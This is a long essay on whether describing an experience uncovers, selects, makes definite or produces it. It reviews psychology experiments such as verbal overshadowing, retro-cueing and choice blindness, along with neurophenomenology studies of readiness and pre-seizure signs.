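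Suppose the twins Krista and Tatiana do share a pain. Tatiana then knows about Krista's pain without watching her face or asking her, so the pain no longer seems private in the sense that only Krista can know it directly. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* raises the question of whether Tatiana's access to her own mental states would still differ from her access to those of Krista's that are also hers. A defender of privacy can reply that Tatiana knows the pain directly because she has it too, so the rule that only someone who has an experience can know it directly still holds. The shared pain would refute the claim that an experience can have only one owner, which most philosophers had thought safer than the claim about knowledge.

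## Does reporting change what is reported? The experiments

If Krista and Tatiana Hogan share their pains, each can know about the other's without asking. Everyone else mostly has to ask, and asking may change the experience. Psychologists usually test for this by giving two groups the same task and having only one group describe what they see, think or remember. The task needs an answer that the experimenter can check, such as which face appeared in a film. Nobody can check a report of a taste or an ache this way, so the results apply to tastes and aches only by extension.

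An experiment can show that reporting has some effect without showing whether reporting uncovered, selected, made definite or produced what people report. These are the same four possibilities as in the case of the coffee drinker.

### Thinking aloud

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the effect of reporting on thought depends on the instructions. A woman adding 38 and 47 in her head can say "fifteen, carry the one" as she goes, because those words are already in her mind. If someone asks her to explain why she carries the one, she has to look for something she was not thinking about, and the search becomes part of her thinking. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would not affect people's performance but that explaining or describing on request would.

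Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the prediction against 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. The average correlation between simply thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking slowed people down.

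This supports the idea of uncovering in the easiest case, where a thought already comes in words and the speaker says it aloud. It doesn't show that the report is complete. A chess player could think aloud, play as well as usual, and never mention the vague sense of danger that made him move his king. The result also offers little reassurance to an interviewer who asks when the bitterness began, because Ericsson and Simon expected that kind of request to change people's thinking. When giving explanations improved people's performance, it presumably did so by producing thoughts they would not otherwise have had.

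Even plain thinking aloud can sometimes change how people perform. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an experiment with Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete patterns. Older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points, while younger adults gained nothing, and nobody knows why. Thinking aloud also changes how long a task seems to last, according to research listed in *Sample records for thinking aloud affect*. This is closer to an effect on experience itself, though the evidence is again what people say, here their estimates of the time.

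In their own experiments, Double and Birney asked people to rate their confidence in each answer on Raven's Matrices. In a sample of older adults, the ratings helped those who already thought well of their reasoning and hurt those who did not. The same thing happened in a later experiment when people rated only their confidence that two squares were the same colour, a judgment unrelated to the test. The effect did not appear when the question left out the word "confident", and it was weaker when "likely" replaced that word. People who gave ratings were also worse at judging afterwards how well they had done, apparently because the ratings drew their attention to what they already believed about themselves. Interviewers have reason to worry about this, since a question like "When did the bitterness arrive?" implies that there was bitterness.

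### Describing a face

The best-known evidence that describing something can make it harder to recognize comes from Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. In 1990 they showed people a short film of a staged bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber's face in writing, while others listed states and their capitals. Those who had described him were worse at picking him out of a lineup of eight photographs. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

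Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating the result. *Why do words hurt* cites a 2001 analysis of the studies done by then, which found a real but small effect. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) describe a later, much larger test in *Registered Replication Report*. Thirty-one laboratories followed one agreed procedure, and people who had described the robber were only 4 percentage points less likely to pick him out.

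Schooler (2014) explains that this first round got the order of his main experiment wrong, a mistake he had missed when he checked the plan. His participants had waited 20 minutes after the film and described the robber just before the lineup. The laboratories had asked for the description straight after the film, before the wait. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, 22 of the laboratories ran a second round in the original order. The difference was then 16 points, compared with 25 in 1990.

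Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, noted that every lineup in this work had included the robber. Someone who fails to pick him may remember him poorly, or may remember him as well as anybody but have become more cautious about accusing people. To tell these explanations apart, they repeated both versions and showed half of the participants a lineup without the robber. The table gives the share of people who correctly picked the robber when he was there, first among those who had described him and then among those who had not.

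| Experiments | Description straight after the film | Description 20 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1990 | 49% against 71% | 39% against 64% |
| Replication, 2014 | 51% against 55% | 38% against 54% |
| Version with robber-free lineups | 52% against 49% | 38% against 62% |

The analysis uses signal detection theory. Every face in a lineup feels familiar to some degree, and the robber's usually feels more familiar than a stranger's. A witness picks the most familiar face if its familiarity passes some threshold. If μ is the average familiarity of each kind of face and σ is how much familiarity varies, the witness's ability to tell the robber from a stranger is

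d′ = (μ_robber − μ_stranger) / σ.

A cautious witness raises the threshold and so makes fewer correct choices and fewer false ones, but d′ stays the same. A worse memory lowers d′. Wilson and colleagues found that describing the robber made people more cautious no matter when they did it, but lowered d′ only when they did it after the 20-minute wait. Even then the practical damage was limited, because high-confidence choices were right 91 per cent of the time after a description and 95 per cent without one.

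The researchers then gave the descriptions to 128 people who had not seen the film and asked them to pick the robber from eight faces. Of those who read a description written straight after the film, 14 per cent chose correctly, compared with 3 per cent of those who read one written 20 minutes later. The late descriptions mentioned fewer of the features that set the robber apart. If witnesses rely on what they have just written, a vague description will mislead them as it misled the readers. Guessing among eight faces would be right about 13 per cent of the time, so readers of even the early descriptions did no better than chance, although the lineup may have favoured some of the other faces.

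Other experiments suggest that the content of a description doesn't fully explain its effect on memory. Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, notes that describing one thing can interfere with memory for a different thing, and that people who write better descriptions often recognise faces no better. In *Do I Know You?*, a letter-identification task impaired face recognition without anyone describing anything. People recognise faces mostly as wholes, and both describing a face and picking out small details seem to make them focus on parts. On this explanation, describing a face impairs recognition only because people describe it one feature at a time.

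Both explanations may be true, and they favour different readings. Looking at parts selects from the experience, whereas relying on a vague description uses something the person produced later. Neither involves damage to the original memory. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino argue in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing* that the original memory survives beside a newer one shaped by words, and that the two compete. They cite the 1990 finding that describing a picture did less harm when people had to recognise it quickly, since people seem to reach the visual memory first. Verbal overshadowing therefore gives little support to the claim that words destroy an experience or to the claim that they complete it.

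Ericsson's and Schooler's results look contradictory, since talking had no effect in one set of studies and did harm in the other. Ericsson (2002) attributes the difference to the procedures. Participants who think aloud are free to say whatever comes to mind. Wilson and colleagues, using the instructions from the replication, told people to describe all of the robber's features and to keep going for the full five minutes, even if they had nothing left to say. A ten-minute interview about a single sip is somewhat similar. Practitioners of the micro-phenomenological interview would answer that they ask people to relive the moment and don't press for a list.

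### What people see at a glance

Sperling's letter grids are a clearer case of a question affecting a report. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* describes a version in which twelve letters in three rows appeared for 50 milliseconds. A tone indicated which row to report, but only after the grid had vanished, so people could not have prepared for a particular row. Since they could name at least three of the four letters in whichever row was cued, at least nine of the twelve must have been available when the tone sounded.

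That information lasts for a few hundred milliseconds, so by the time someone has named one row, the others have gone. This is a clear example of selection, because the report is accurate but covers only one row, and a different tone would have led to an equally accurate report of entirely different letters.

Researchers still disagree about what people experienced before the tone. Block thinks that people experienced all the letters and that only the few they picked out became available for speech and reasoning. In his phrase, experience "overflows" what people can access. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* explains that this view implies people can have experiences they aren't aware of having. On Block's account, the tone gives people access to a row they had already seen in detail.

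Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues reply that the detailed experience is an illusion. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* reports their argument that people can attend to any detail they like, and so come to believe that they experience all the details at once. Similarly, someone who finds the fridge light on every time he opens the door could conclude that it is always on. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* sets Sperling's result against experiments in which people who are busy with something else fail to notice large changes in a scene or an unexpected object. If people saw as much as they think, they should notice these changes and objects.

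Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, starts from the theory that an experience is conscious only when the person has some thought of being in that state. This theory rules out conscious experience that goes beyond the person's awareness of it. But it doesn't imply that people saw only four letters and a blank. They could have been aware of a grid full of letters without being aware of each one as an R or a K. The tone would then make them aware of the particular letters in one row.

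So the same results fit uncovering an experience of the letters, making it definite or, on Dehaene's view, producing it when people had only thought they saw the letters. All sides accept Sperling's measurements of what people could report after a tone. They disagree about whether a person can experience a particular letter without being able to do anything with it, and it's difficult to see how a further report could settle that.

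### Seeing something after it has gone

In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues flashed a striped patch so faint that people often did not see it at all, and drew attention to its position only after it had disappeared. This late cue made people better at telling which way the stripes tilted and more likely to say that they had seen them.

One possibility is that the cue sharpened a vague impression. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested this by asking people to reproduce the tilt. Someone who saw nothing will guess, and guesses fall evenly over every possible angle. Someone who saw the stripes will answer near the true angle, with some spread. If e is the error in degrees, g the proportion of guesses and f(e) a bell-shaped curve around zero, the answers should follow the pattern

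p(e) = (1 − g) f(e) + g/180.

A cue that sharpened a vague impression would make the bell narrower, while one that led people to see stripes they would otherwise have missed would reduce g. Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement came from a fall in guessing, which means that people who got a late cue saw the stripes more often but not much more precisely.

This counts against the idea that the cue makes an indefinite experience definite, at least for faint flashes. Either the cue produced an experience that would not otherwise have occurred, or, as Block would say, it revealed one that would have gone unnoticed. Sergent's group prefers to say that the cue triggers the experience. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that late cues help even when nothing prompts people to hold the target in memory for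 a response. In *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words*, late cues gave listeners conscious access to spoken words they had missed while attending to the other ear.

An event can therefore influence whether someone experiences something that has already ended, so it is less strange to suggest that a question could too. But the delay has to be very short. Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, cite an experiment in which a cue helped when it came 150 milliseconds after the target, but helped little or not at all after 450. They also point out that the cues in earlier successful experiments always carried information about location, such as a sound in one ear, so a mere reminder to pay attention may do nothing. An interviewer who asks about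 the sip a minute later is far too late to affect what the tongue and brain briefly held, and the question can only act on a memory.

### Introspecting as an activity

People may perceive differently when they know they will have to describe what they perceive, even before anyone asks them a question. Morten Overgaard and colleagues (2006) had people try to detect a stimulus that a mask made hard to see, sometimes with instructions to introspect and sometimes without. The brain's electrical responses differed between the two conditions, starting at a stage of processing that researchers usually place before conscious perception.

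Bitbol and Petitmengin take this as support for their view that introspecting is a modified way of perceiving rather than a way of looking inward. If so, introspecting produces a somewhat different experience from the start, and the drinker who expects an interview experiences the sip slightly differently from the one who doesn't. Brain responses can't show whether the person feels a difference, or how large it is. Attending closely to anything changes brain responses, and so would many instructions unrelated to introspection.

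The wrong question can greatly change the answers. Hurlburt (2018), who samples experience with random beeps, compares two studies of whether people silently say the words as they read. Readers reported doing so about 59 per cent of the time in Moore and Schwitzgebel's study, and about 3 per cent of the time in his own team's. Some of Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers may have misreported how they had been reading. It's also possible that expecting a question about inner speech led readers to speak inwardly, in which case more of their reports were correct, but the study had caused some of the inner speech they reported.

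### Learning the words

Varela's claim that describing experience gives it new distinctions seems most plausible for people who have practiced such description for years. Wine tasters, for example, learn to say more about wine. To find out whether they also become better at telling smells apart, researchers have to use tests that don't depend on verbal descriptions.

Wendy Parr and colleagues (2002) compared expert wine judges with novices. The experts were no better at detecting faint smells or naming smells, but they were better at recognising smells they had met earlier in the experiment. Within the sample, people who were good at naming smells were not especially good at recognising them. The experts' advantage therefore seems to come from practice in smelling, and their vocabulary may follow from that practice. Practice may well have given them distinctions they once lacked, but on this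 evidence, describing smells did not. Because people were not randomly assigned to become wine judges, the experts may have been better at recognising smells before they trained.

Research on colour words suggests the opposite. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the one at the top. Russian speakers answered faster when the bottom two had different Russian names, but English speakers did not. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. So the words did speed up the comparison, but apparently by helping at the moment of choice. If they had permanently changed how the blues looked, rehearsing digits should have made no difference.

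Schooler and Joseph Melcher had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then try to recognise it. Verbal overshadowing depended on vocabulary. Describing the wine did not impair recognition in novices or trained experts, but it did in people who drank wine regularly and had never learned to talk about it. These people could presumably taste more differences than they could name. The result fits Varela's insistence on training, since a person with suitable words loses less by using them. It also means interviewers should worry most about people who know a taste well but have never had to describe it, which includes most coffee drinkers.

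These studies support the idea that words and training change later experiences, or at least later judgements. They give no reason to think that finding the right word changes how an already swallowed mouthful tasted.

### Explaining a choice that nobody made

People are sometimes plainly wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choices by the knit or the feel. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the processes behind their choices, and explain those choices with general theories about why people choose things. *Introspection, What?* groups the two researchers with others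 who think self-knowledge rests largely on such theories and on watching one's own behaviour.

The shoppers were wrong about the cause of their choice, but they may still have been right that the stocking felt soft. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they defended a choice they had not made, and a few praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers found that explanations for swapped and unswapped faces hardly differed in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

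The same group later set up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers chose between two jams and then tasted what they thought was their favourite again, but the experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the jars. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, many explained what they liked about the wrong one. They were describing the jam they were tasting as they spoke, but giving it as the reason for having chosen the other. This suggests that a fluent, sincere account of an earlier taste can actually describe a different one.

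Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) used the swapped photographs to test the elicitation interview. With the interview, the share of swaps that people noticed rose from about 30 to about 80 per cent, the rise that Bitbol and Petitmengin cite. This is probably the best experimental evidence that the elicitation interview works, and it counts against the idea that people have no access to how they choose. Without the interview, people relied on the photograph in their hand, but with it they evidently had access to something that the photograph could not supply.

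But the result concerns accuracy, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the face the person pointed to. The person had made that choice before the interview began, so the interviewer could neither create it nor make it more definite. The interview helped people recall a public fact about their own behaviour, but the score would be the same whether it also helped them recall how the choice had felt or filled that in. For example, a participant might recall a slight tightening in the chest as she looked at the woman on the left. If she now notices the swap, she has remembered her choice correctly, but the tightening may still have come from the interview.

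Wilson and colleagues' point about cautious witnesses applies here too. A person who has talked at length about one choice may become suspicious, and so catch more swaps without remembering any better. To rule this out, the experimenters need to know how often interviewed people said that an unswapped photograph was the wrong one. The interview also gave people more time to recall the face, so a fair comparison group would spend as long talking about it without the interview method.

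### How to tell uncovering from making definite

An experiment on the sip would need to let people show what they tasted without describing it. Suppose they drink through a tube, so that the experimenter can control when a bitter liquid joins a neutral one. After the first sip, the experimenter asks some people a question suggesting that the bitterness came early, asks others one suggesting that it came late, and asks the rest nothing. Everyone then takes more sips, in which the bitterness arrives at different times, and says only whether each one matches the first.

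The sips a person accepts as matching cover a range of timings. The width of the range shows how definite the timing was for that person, and its centre shows what the timing was. The experimenter can also check whether people still match the heat and smell of the first sip correctly. The four readings lead to different predictions.

| What the question does | Width of the accepted range | Centre of the range | Memory for heat and smell |
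|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovers | Narrow even without a question | The same whichever way the question leans | Unaffected |
| Selects | Narrow even without a question | The same whichever way the question leans | Worse after a question about timing |
| Makes definite | Wide without a question, narrow after one | Follows the question, but stays inside the earlier range | Unaffected |
| Produces | Narrow after a question | Follows the question, even outside the earlier range | Could go either way |

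Forgetting could produce the same results, because someone who has forgotten the timing will also accept a wide range and follow a hint. Varying the delay would help, since forgetting is an unlikely explanation if the range is as wide two seconds after the sip as it is two minutes after. A harder objection comes from Block's side of the argument about letters. The drinker might have experienced a definite timing that was never available for comparing sips. No experiment of this kind could exclude that, so it would show only whether the drinker had a definite timing available to use.

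Parts of this design exist already. Thibault and colleagues' method separates having no answer from having an imprecise one, but it used a cue to attention, not a description. Lee White, Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer (2014) tested description more directly in *Sometimes It Does Hurt to Ask*. They showed people an appealing picture followed by an unappealing one, or the reverse. Everyone rated the second picture, but only some people also rated the first. Those who did rated the second more extremely, as if rating the first had fixed their impression of it and sharpened the contrast.

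White, Pothos and Busemeyer had predicted this with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In the model, an impression has no settled value until the person states it. This is a precise version of the making-definite reading, and it puts Bitbol and Petitmengin's analogy with physics to an experimental test. But the results can also be explained without assuming this. People who have to rate a picture probably look at it harder, which might make it provide a stronger contrast even if their impression of it was definite all along. Measuring the range of ratings people would accept for the first picture, with and without having stated one, would help separate the two explanations.

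## Can first-person descriptions be checked? What neurophenomenology has shown

Experimenters who ask people to match sips of coffee can learn something about an experience without relying on anyone's description of it. Varela wanted people to be able to check the descriptions too. He and Shear called this intersubjective validation, and his claim that experience is personal but not private depends on it. Checking works only if other people can sometimes find out that a description is wrong. Several interviewers could question the same person separately and compare the results. Researchers could also compare a description with something anyone can observe, such as a reaction time or a brain recording. Varela and his colleagues in Paris made this second kind of comparison in an experiment published in 2002, the year after he died.

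### Waiting for a hidden shape

A person's brain responds differently each time they see the same picture, and researchers usually average out the differences as noise. In *Guiding the study of brain dynamics by using first-person data* (2002), Antoine Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela tried to explain the variation instead. They suspected that much of it came from the person's state of mind, which might be alert on one trial and distracted on the next.

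Four people took part. On each trial, a subject stared for seven seconds at a pattern of dots with no depth. The pattern then changed slightly so that each eye received a different version, and the dots fused into a three-dimensional shape. He pressed a button when the shape had fully emerged and then briefly described his experience. Electrodes on his scalp recorded his brain's electrical activity throughout.

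Before the recordings, the subjects practised the task many times, attending to how the shape appeared to them as well as to what it was. Some already knew how to suspend their beliefs about an experience. The experimenters guided the others with open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. One subject replied that he had felt a growing expectation, though not of any particular object, and then a sense of confirmation. Lutz and Thompson explain in a longer 2003 account of the experiment that the subjects worked out their own labels for such states during training and used them in the recordings.

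The researchers sorted the labels into three categories. In steady readiness, subjects said they had been "present" or well prepared and had seen the shape at once, with a feeling of continuity. In fragmented readiness, they had tried to prepare but had been tired, distracted or silently talking to themselves, and the shape surprised them a little. In unreadiness, the shape interrupted a thought, and they saw it only because their eyes happened to be in the right position. Two subjects drifted into unreadiness, while the other two brought it on deliberately by daydreaming, making plans or picturing something. One subject described a state of open attention without active preparation, which he found quite unlike steady readiness.

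The researchers then analysed the recordings separately for each category, looking mainly for phase synchrony. Groups of neurons produce electrical rhythms, and two groups are in synchrony if the peaks of one rhythm keep a constant distance from the peaks of the other, however strong or weak the rhythms are. A common measure takes the lag between two electrodes on trial n, expressed as an angle θ_n, and calculates over N trials

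R = | (1/N) Σ exp(iθ_n) |.

Each trial contributes an arrow of length one in the direction θ_n, and R is the length of the average arrow. If the lag is the same on every trial, R is 1. If the lags are scattered evenly, the arrows cancel out and R is close to 0.

Lutz and Thompson present one subject's results in detail. When he reported steady readiness, signals from electrodes over the front of his head synchronized early in the wait and generally stayed synchronized, and he pressed the button after about 300 milliseconds on average. When he reported spontaneous unreadiness, no stable pattern formed before the shape appeared. The shape's arrival then disrupted the synchrony between the front and back of his head, a frontal pattern formed only slowly, and he took about 600 milliseconds to respond. *Neurophenomenology revisited* (Olivares, Vargas and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures as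 a difference between prepared and unprepared subjects, but they come from different trials with the same man, so the difference can't be due to some people being quicker than others.

In all four subjects, the fast gamma rhythms grew stronger during the wait only on the prepared trials. The patterns of synchrony varied widely between subjects in location, frequency and timing, but each person's pattern stayed much the same over several days. In one subject, for example, synchrony at 36 hertz increased in three separate recordings.

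This is good evidence that the labels corresponded to something, since they separated trials that would otherwise have looked like the same task with random variation. The absence of a pattern on unready trials is weaker evidence, because Lutz and Thompson had only 38 such trials from the subject they describe in detail, compared with 154 steady ones, and a weak pattern is harder to detect in fewer trials. Each person also had a different pattern, so researchers could not tell from a stranger's recording whether that person was ready without first matching the stranger's recordings with their reports.

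### Did the training find the categories or make them?

Lutz wrote in a short summary that the subjects defined their categories "in dialogue with the experimenters". The task also made some distinctions easier to notice than others, since anyone who has to stare at dots for seven seconds and then respond quickly is likely to notice whether they were ready. Individual subjects drew finer distinctions, such as how the shape unfolded, but the researchers didn't investigate these. Two subjects made themselves unready by daydreaming, and they hardly needed training to discover an unreadiness they had brought about on purpose.

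The reports are also open to doubt because subjects labelled each trial after pressing the button. A subject who notices that the shape took a while to appear may conclude that he was unprepared. The synchrony before the shape appeared does not rule this out. If his brain state during the wait affects how fast he sees the shape, and he judges his readiness by his speed, his labels will match the earlier brain state even if he remembers nothing about the wait. Researchers could test this by comparing trials with the same reaction time but different labels, or by sometimes stopping a trial before the shape appears and asking for a label then.

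Even if the labels describe the wait, training may have changed what the wait was like. Lutz and Thompson accept this and call it an advantage, because training makes an experience stable enough to describe. Dreyfus had raised this objection, and they reply that, by his reasoning, no adult could gain any insight into their experience as a child.

They are right that people can change and still understand their past better. An adult may see that what he felt towards his brother as a child was jealousy, though the child could not have said so. But adults also misremember their childhoods, so the possibility of insight doesn't show that these subjects had it. Lutz and Thompson admit that nobody knows how far the results apply to untrained people. An experimenter could record people's brain activity before training and see whether the same frontal pattern already preceded their quick responses.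 If it did, the training would not have created that difference in the brain, though it might still have created the feeling of readiness.

### How a micro-phenomenological interview runs

The subjects in Paris described each of many trials in a few words, whereas a micro-phenomenological interviewer may spend an hour on a few seconds of experience. Petitmengin, who did her doctorate under Varela, adapted the interview from one that the French psychologist Pierre Vermersch had developed for education and the study of professional work. *Describing one's subjective experience in the second person* (Petitmengin, 2006) presents it as a way to help even untrained people describe their experience precisely.

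Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues (2023), in *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview*, explain the procedure with the example of someone who has just remembered their grandmother. The interviewer focuses on one occasion of remembering, ideally lasting a few seconds, rather than on remembering in general. She helps the person recall it, much as people search for lost keys by picturing where they last had them. She asks where the person was, whether they were sitting or standing, and what they could hear.

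Once the moment is vivid, he goes through it from start to finish while she asks only open questions, such as "What happened then?", without telling him which part interests her. She then repeats his account in his own words, sometimes copying his gestures, so that he can correct or extend it. She returns to particular points only after this. If he says that his grandmother's hand came to mind first, she asks how he recalled it, and he may notice that the image was blurred or had no colour. She avoids asking why he recalled the hand, because he could only speculate. He should also say when he is unsure, which interviewers regard as a sign that a report is authentic.

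This is more careful than asking a coffee drinker where the bitterness was, which assumes it had a location. But the interviewer still chooses which remarks to follow up, so even without suggesting anything she can lead the person to say far more about one part of the moment than another.

Heimann tells her interviewee that subjective experience is "private" in the sense that other people's observations and physiological measurements can reveal only so much about it. So people working in Varela's tradition still use the word he rejected. Heimann and the interviewee also agree on a "privacy contract", which lets him withhold anything he is uncomfortable sharing. What he withholds is private in the more ordinary sense that he could have told her but chose not to.

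### From transcripts to shared structures

Analysts start by setting aside what practitioners call "satellites", such as judgements, explanations and background information. They put the remaining statements in the order things happened, since people often recount events out of order. Then they group statements about the same feature under a more general description. They keep how the experience unfolded separate from what it was like at any one point. This gives a structure for each interview, and analysts compare several of these to look for a generic structure that all the interviews share, which is the kind of invariant Varela hoped for.

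Suppose one coffee drinker says that the bitterness "closed in", another that it began at the edges of the tongue, and a third that it was at the sides and then everywhere. An analyst might reasonably write that the taste spread inward for all three, though this fits the third drinker less well. The analyst could also write, more generally, that the taste changed over time, but hardly anyone's transcript would conflict with that. Agreement on a generic structure is therefore good evidence only if the structure is specific enough that some transcripts could have contradicted it.

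Two analysts could work separately on the same transcripts and compare results. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. If p_o is the proportion of cases on which the analysts agree, and p_e the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two analysts could agree on many of the 154 steady and 38 unready trials by chance. If each called about 80 per cent of the trials steady at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of them. Agreement on 84 per cent would therefore give a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Lutz and Thompson give no such figure for the readiness categories, so readers can't tell whether another team would have sorted the subjects' descriptions in the same way.

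A high kappa would show that two analysts read the transcripts alike, but a leading question from the interviewer would mislead both analysts equally. Intersubjective validation depends more on whether different interviewers get the same description from the same person. Olivares and colleagues call the comparison of results across participants and interviewers the "validation" problem, and they consider it a continuing challenge for second-person methods.

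One proposal is a "double-blind interview", named after drug trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Hurlburt discusses it in *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience* (2011) as a way to evaluate both his random beeps and the interview that Vermersch and Petitmengin developed. In the hidden-shape experiment, this could mean using interviewers who did not know the hypothesis or how quickly the subject had pressed the button. If their interviews still yielded the same categories, unintended cues like those that guided Clever Hans would be a much less likely explanation.

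### Signs of a coming seizure

Researchers can check descriptions of epilepsy in a way they can't check descriptions of taste, because a seizure happens at a definite time and other people can observe it. Petitmengin and her colleagues interviewed patients about the period before their seizures, and some learned to notice signs that one was coming. Froese and Sykes explain that noticing these signs could let people protect themselves from injury.

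Neurologists already knew from electrodes inside the skull that groups of neurons around the place where a seizure starts become less synchronised beforehand, but had assumed that this began about five minutes before the seizure. In the interviews, patients recalled changes that began hours before a seizure. The researchers went back to the recordings and, according to Froese and Sykes, found that the loss of synchrony began around five hours before.

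This is the best example so far of a description contributing to brain science, since it led researchers to examine a part of the recording they had ignored. Varela's rule of mutual constraints also requires recordings to influence descriptions. Lutz and Thompson cite the epilepsy research as a preliminary example of mutual constraints, but its clearest part is the influence of the patients' descriptions on the study of the recordings.

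Hindsight is a problem here because the patients already knew they had had a seizure when they recalled what came before it. Suppose a woman has seizures on three days in a month and remembers feeling oddly tired before each one. If she felt the same on 15 other days, the chance of a seizure on a tired day is only one in six, compared with one in ten on any day. To find out how well tiredness predicts her seizures, she would have to record it whenever she felt it, before she knew whether a seizure would follow. The five-hour change in the recordings also needs to be tested on new data, because someone who searches many hours of recordings for an early change may find one by chance.

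Even a perfect warning sign would confirm only part of a patient's description. If her unease reliably comes four hours before a seizure, she is right about when it comes and that it means something. Other people could learn this about her experience from her, and even tell another patient what to watch for, but they would not know whether "unease" accurately describes how it felt.

### Interviewing the interviewers

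Heimann and colleagues used micro-phenomenological interviews to try to find out what makes a good micro-phenomenological interview. Heimann interviewed five experienced researchers who use the method. She asked each to remember one successful and one challenging piece of work with it, and then interviewed them about how they had searched their memories and chosen. Asking about the original interviews would have been harder, because they might have lasted for hours and taken place long ago. Boelsbjerg, the first interviewee, sat with her eyes closed for about 40 seconds before choosing, and Heimann interviewed her about those seconds.

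The researchers unexpectedly found that interviewers judge an interview partly by whether they feel a connection with the other person. Varela and Shear would have welcomed this, while Dennett would have suspected unintended cues. Heimann and Boelsbjerg were friends as well as colleagues, which may have helped Boelsbjerg describe her experience openly but may also have led her to say what her friend hoped to hear.

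We can't tell which from the study, because it tested what practitioners value, not whether the interviews they call good are more accurate. *Re-viewing from within* (Froese, Gould and Barrett, 2011) describes using interview methods to study interviews themselves as one way researchers are validating first- and second-person methods. This can reveal what interviewers do without noticing, but it is a poor test of accuracy. If interviewers tend to produce the details they ask about, they will also do so when the topic is an interview. The experiment with swapped photographs is a better test of accuracy.

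### What do trained reports add?

Experimenters have long asked their subjects what they noticed. Froese, Gould and Barrett observe that experimenters sometimes use introspection and debriefing interviews to design their studies, but rarely describe or evaluate these methods in print. Neurophenomenologists at least make the methods explicit. It is harder to say whether they do more than this, and Bayne (2004), in *Closing the gap*, asked how far neurophenomenology is a distinctive and unified research programme.

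Lutz responds to Bayne's essay in *Introduction* (2004), his introduction to the journal issue that contained it. Bayne's view, as Lutz reports it, is that Husserl's method has no special claim to describe experience and does not differ from introspection. Lutz replies that some phenomenological methods involve simply noticing an experience without judging it, while introspection involves a more active kind of attention. But he thinks experimenters should care less about this contrast than about getting beyond what he calls the "just-take-a-look" attitude.

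This reply makes the issue empirical rather than philosophical. If training makes people better observers, their reports should match reaction times, brain recordings or other evidence more closely than quick reports do. The 2002 experiment did not compare the two. Untrained subjects might have done as well by rating their readiness from one to five after each trial, because "ready" is an everyday word and the main results depend only on whether people were ready or distracted. The experiment would have been stronger evidence for training if a distinction that only trained subjects drew, such as open attention without preparation, had matched a reliable difference in brain activity across several people.

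In *Toward a neurophenomenology as an account of generative passages* (2002), Lutz claimed that the approach is fruitful because it produces new data. That seems true, since nobody would have sorted the trials that way without asking the subjects. But that is a reason to ask people about their state of mind, and a simple rating would do that too.

Lutz and Thompson also present Dennett with a dilemma. If he rejects methods that train people to observe their experience, his heterophenomenology is too limited, and if he accepts them, it becomes phenomenology. But Dennett can accept these methods without giving up heterophenomenology, because he could treat a trained subject's report with the same neutrality as any other.

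Bayne's other objection, as Lutz reports it, is that neurophenomenologists want experience to be irreducible to brain processes but also hope to explain the causes at work in conscious activity. Lutz and Thompson reply by setting aside the hard problem, because they reject the opposition between mental and physical it relies on. They try only to relate descriptions of experience to findings about the brain, and they hope to do so without reducing one to the other. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that a successful experiment would not show that experience is irreducible.

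### Does experience itself make a difference?

Froese and Sykes are sympathetic critics who think neurophenomenologists have become too modest. They identify three commitments in Varela's work: to investigate experience rigorously, to study the brain as part of a living body in a world, and to treat experience as having effects of its own. Most researchers have pursued only the first, and no study has yet combined all three. Even the epilepsy researchers, who were interested in whether patients could act to prevent a seizure, did not explain how a person's experience could change what neurons do.

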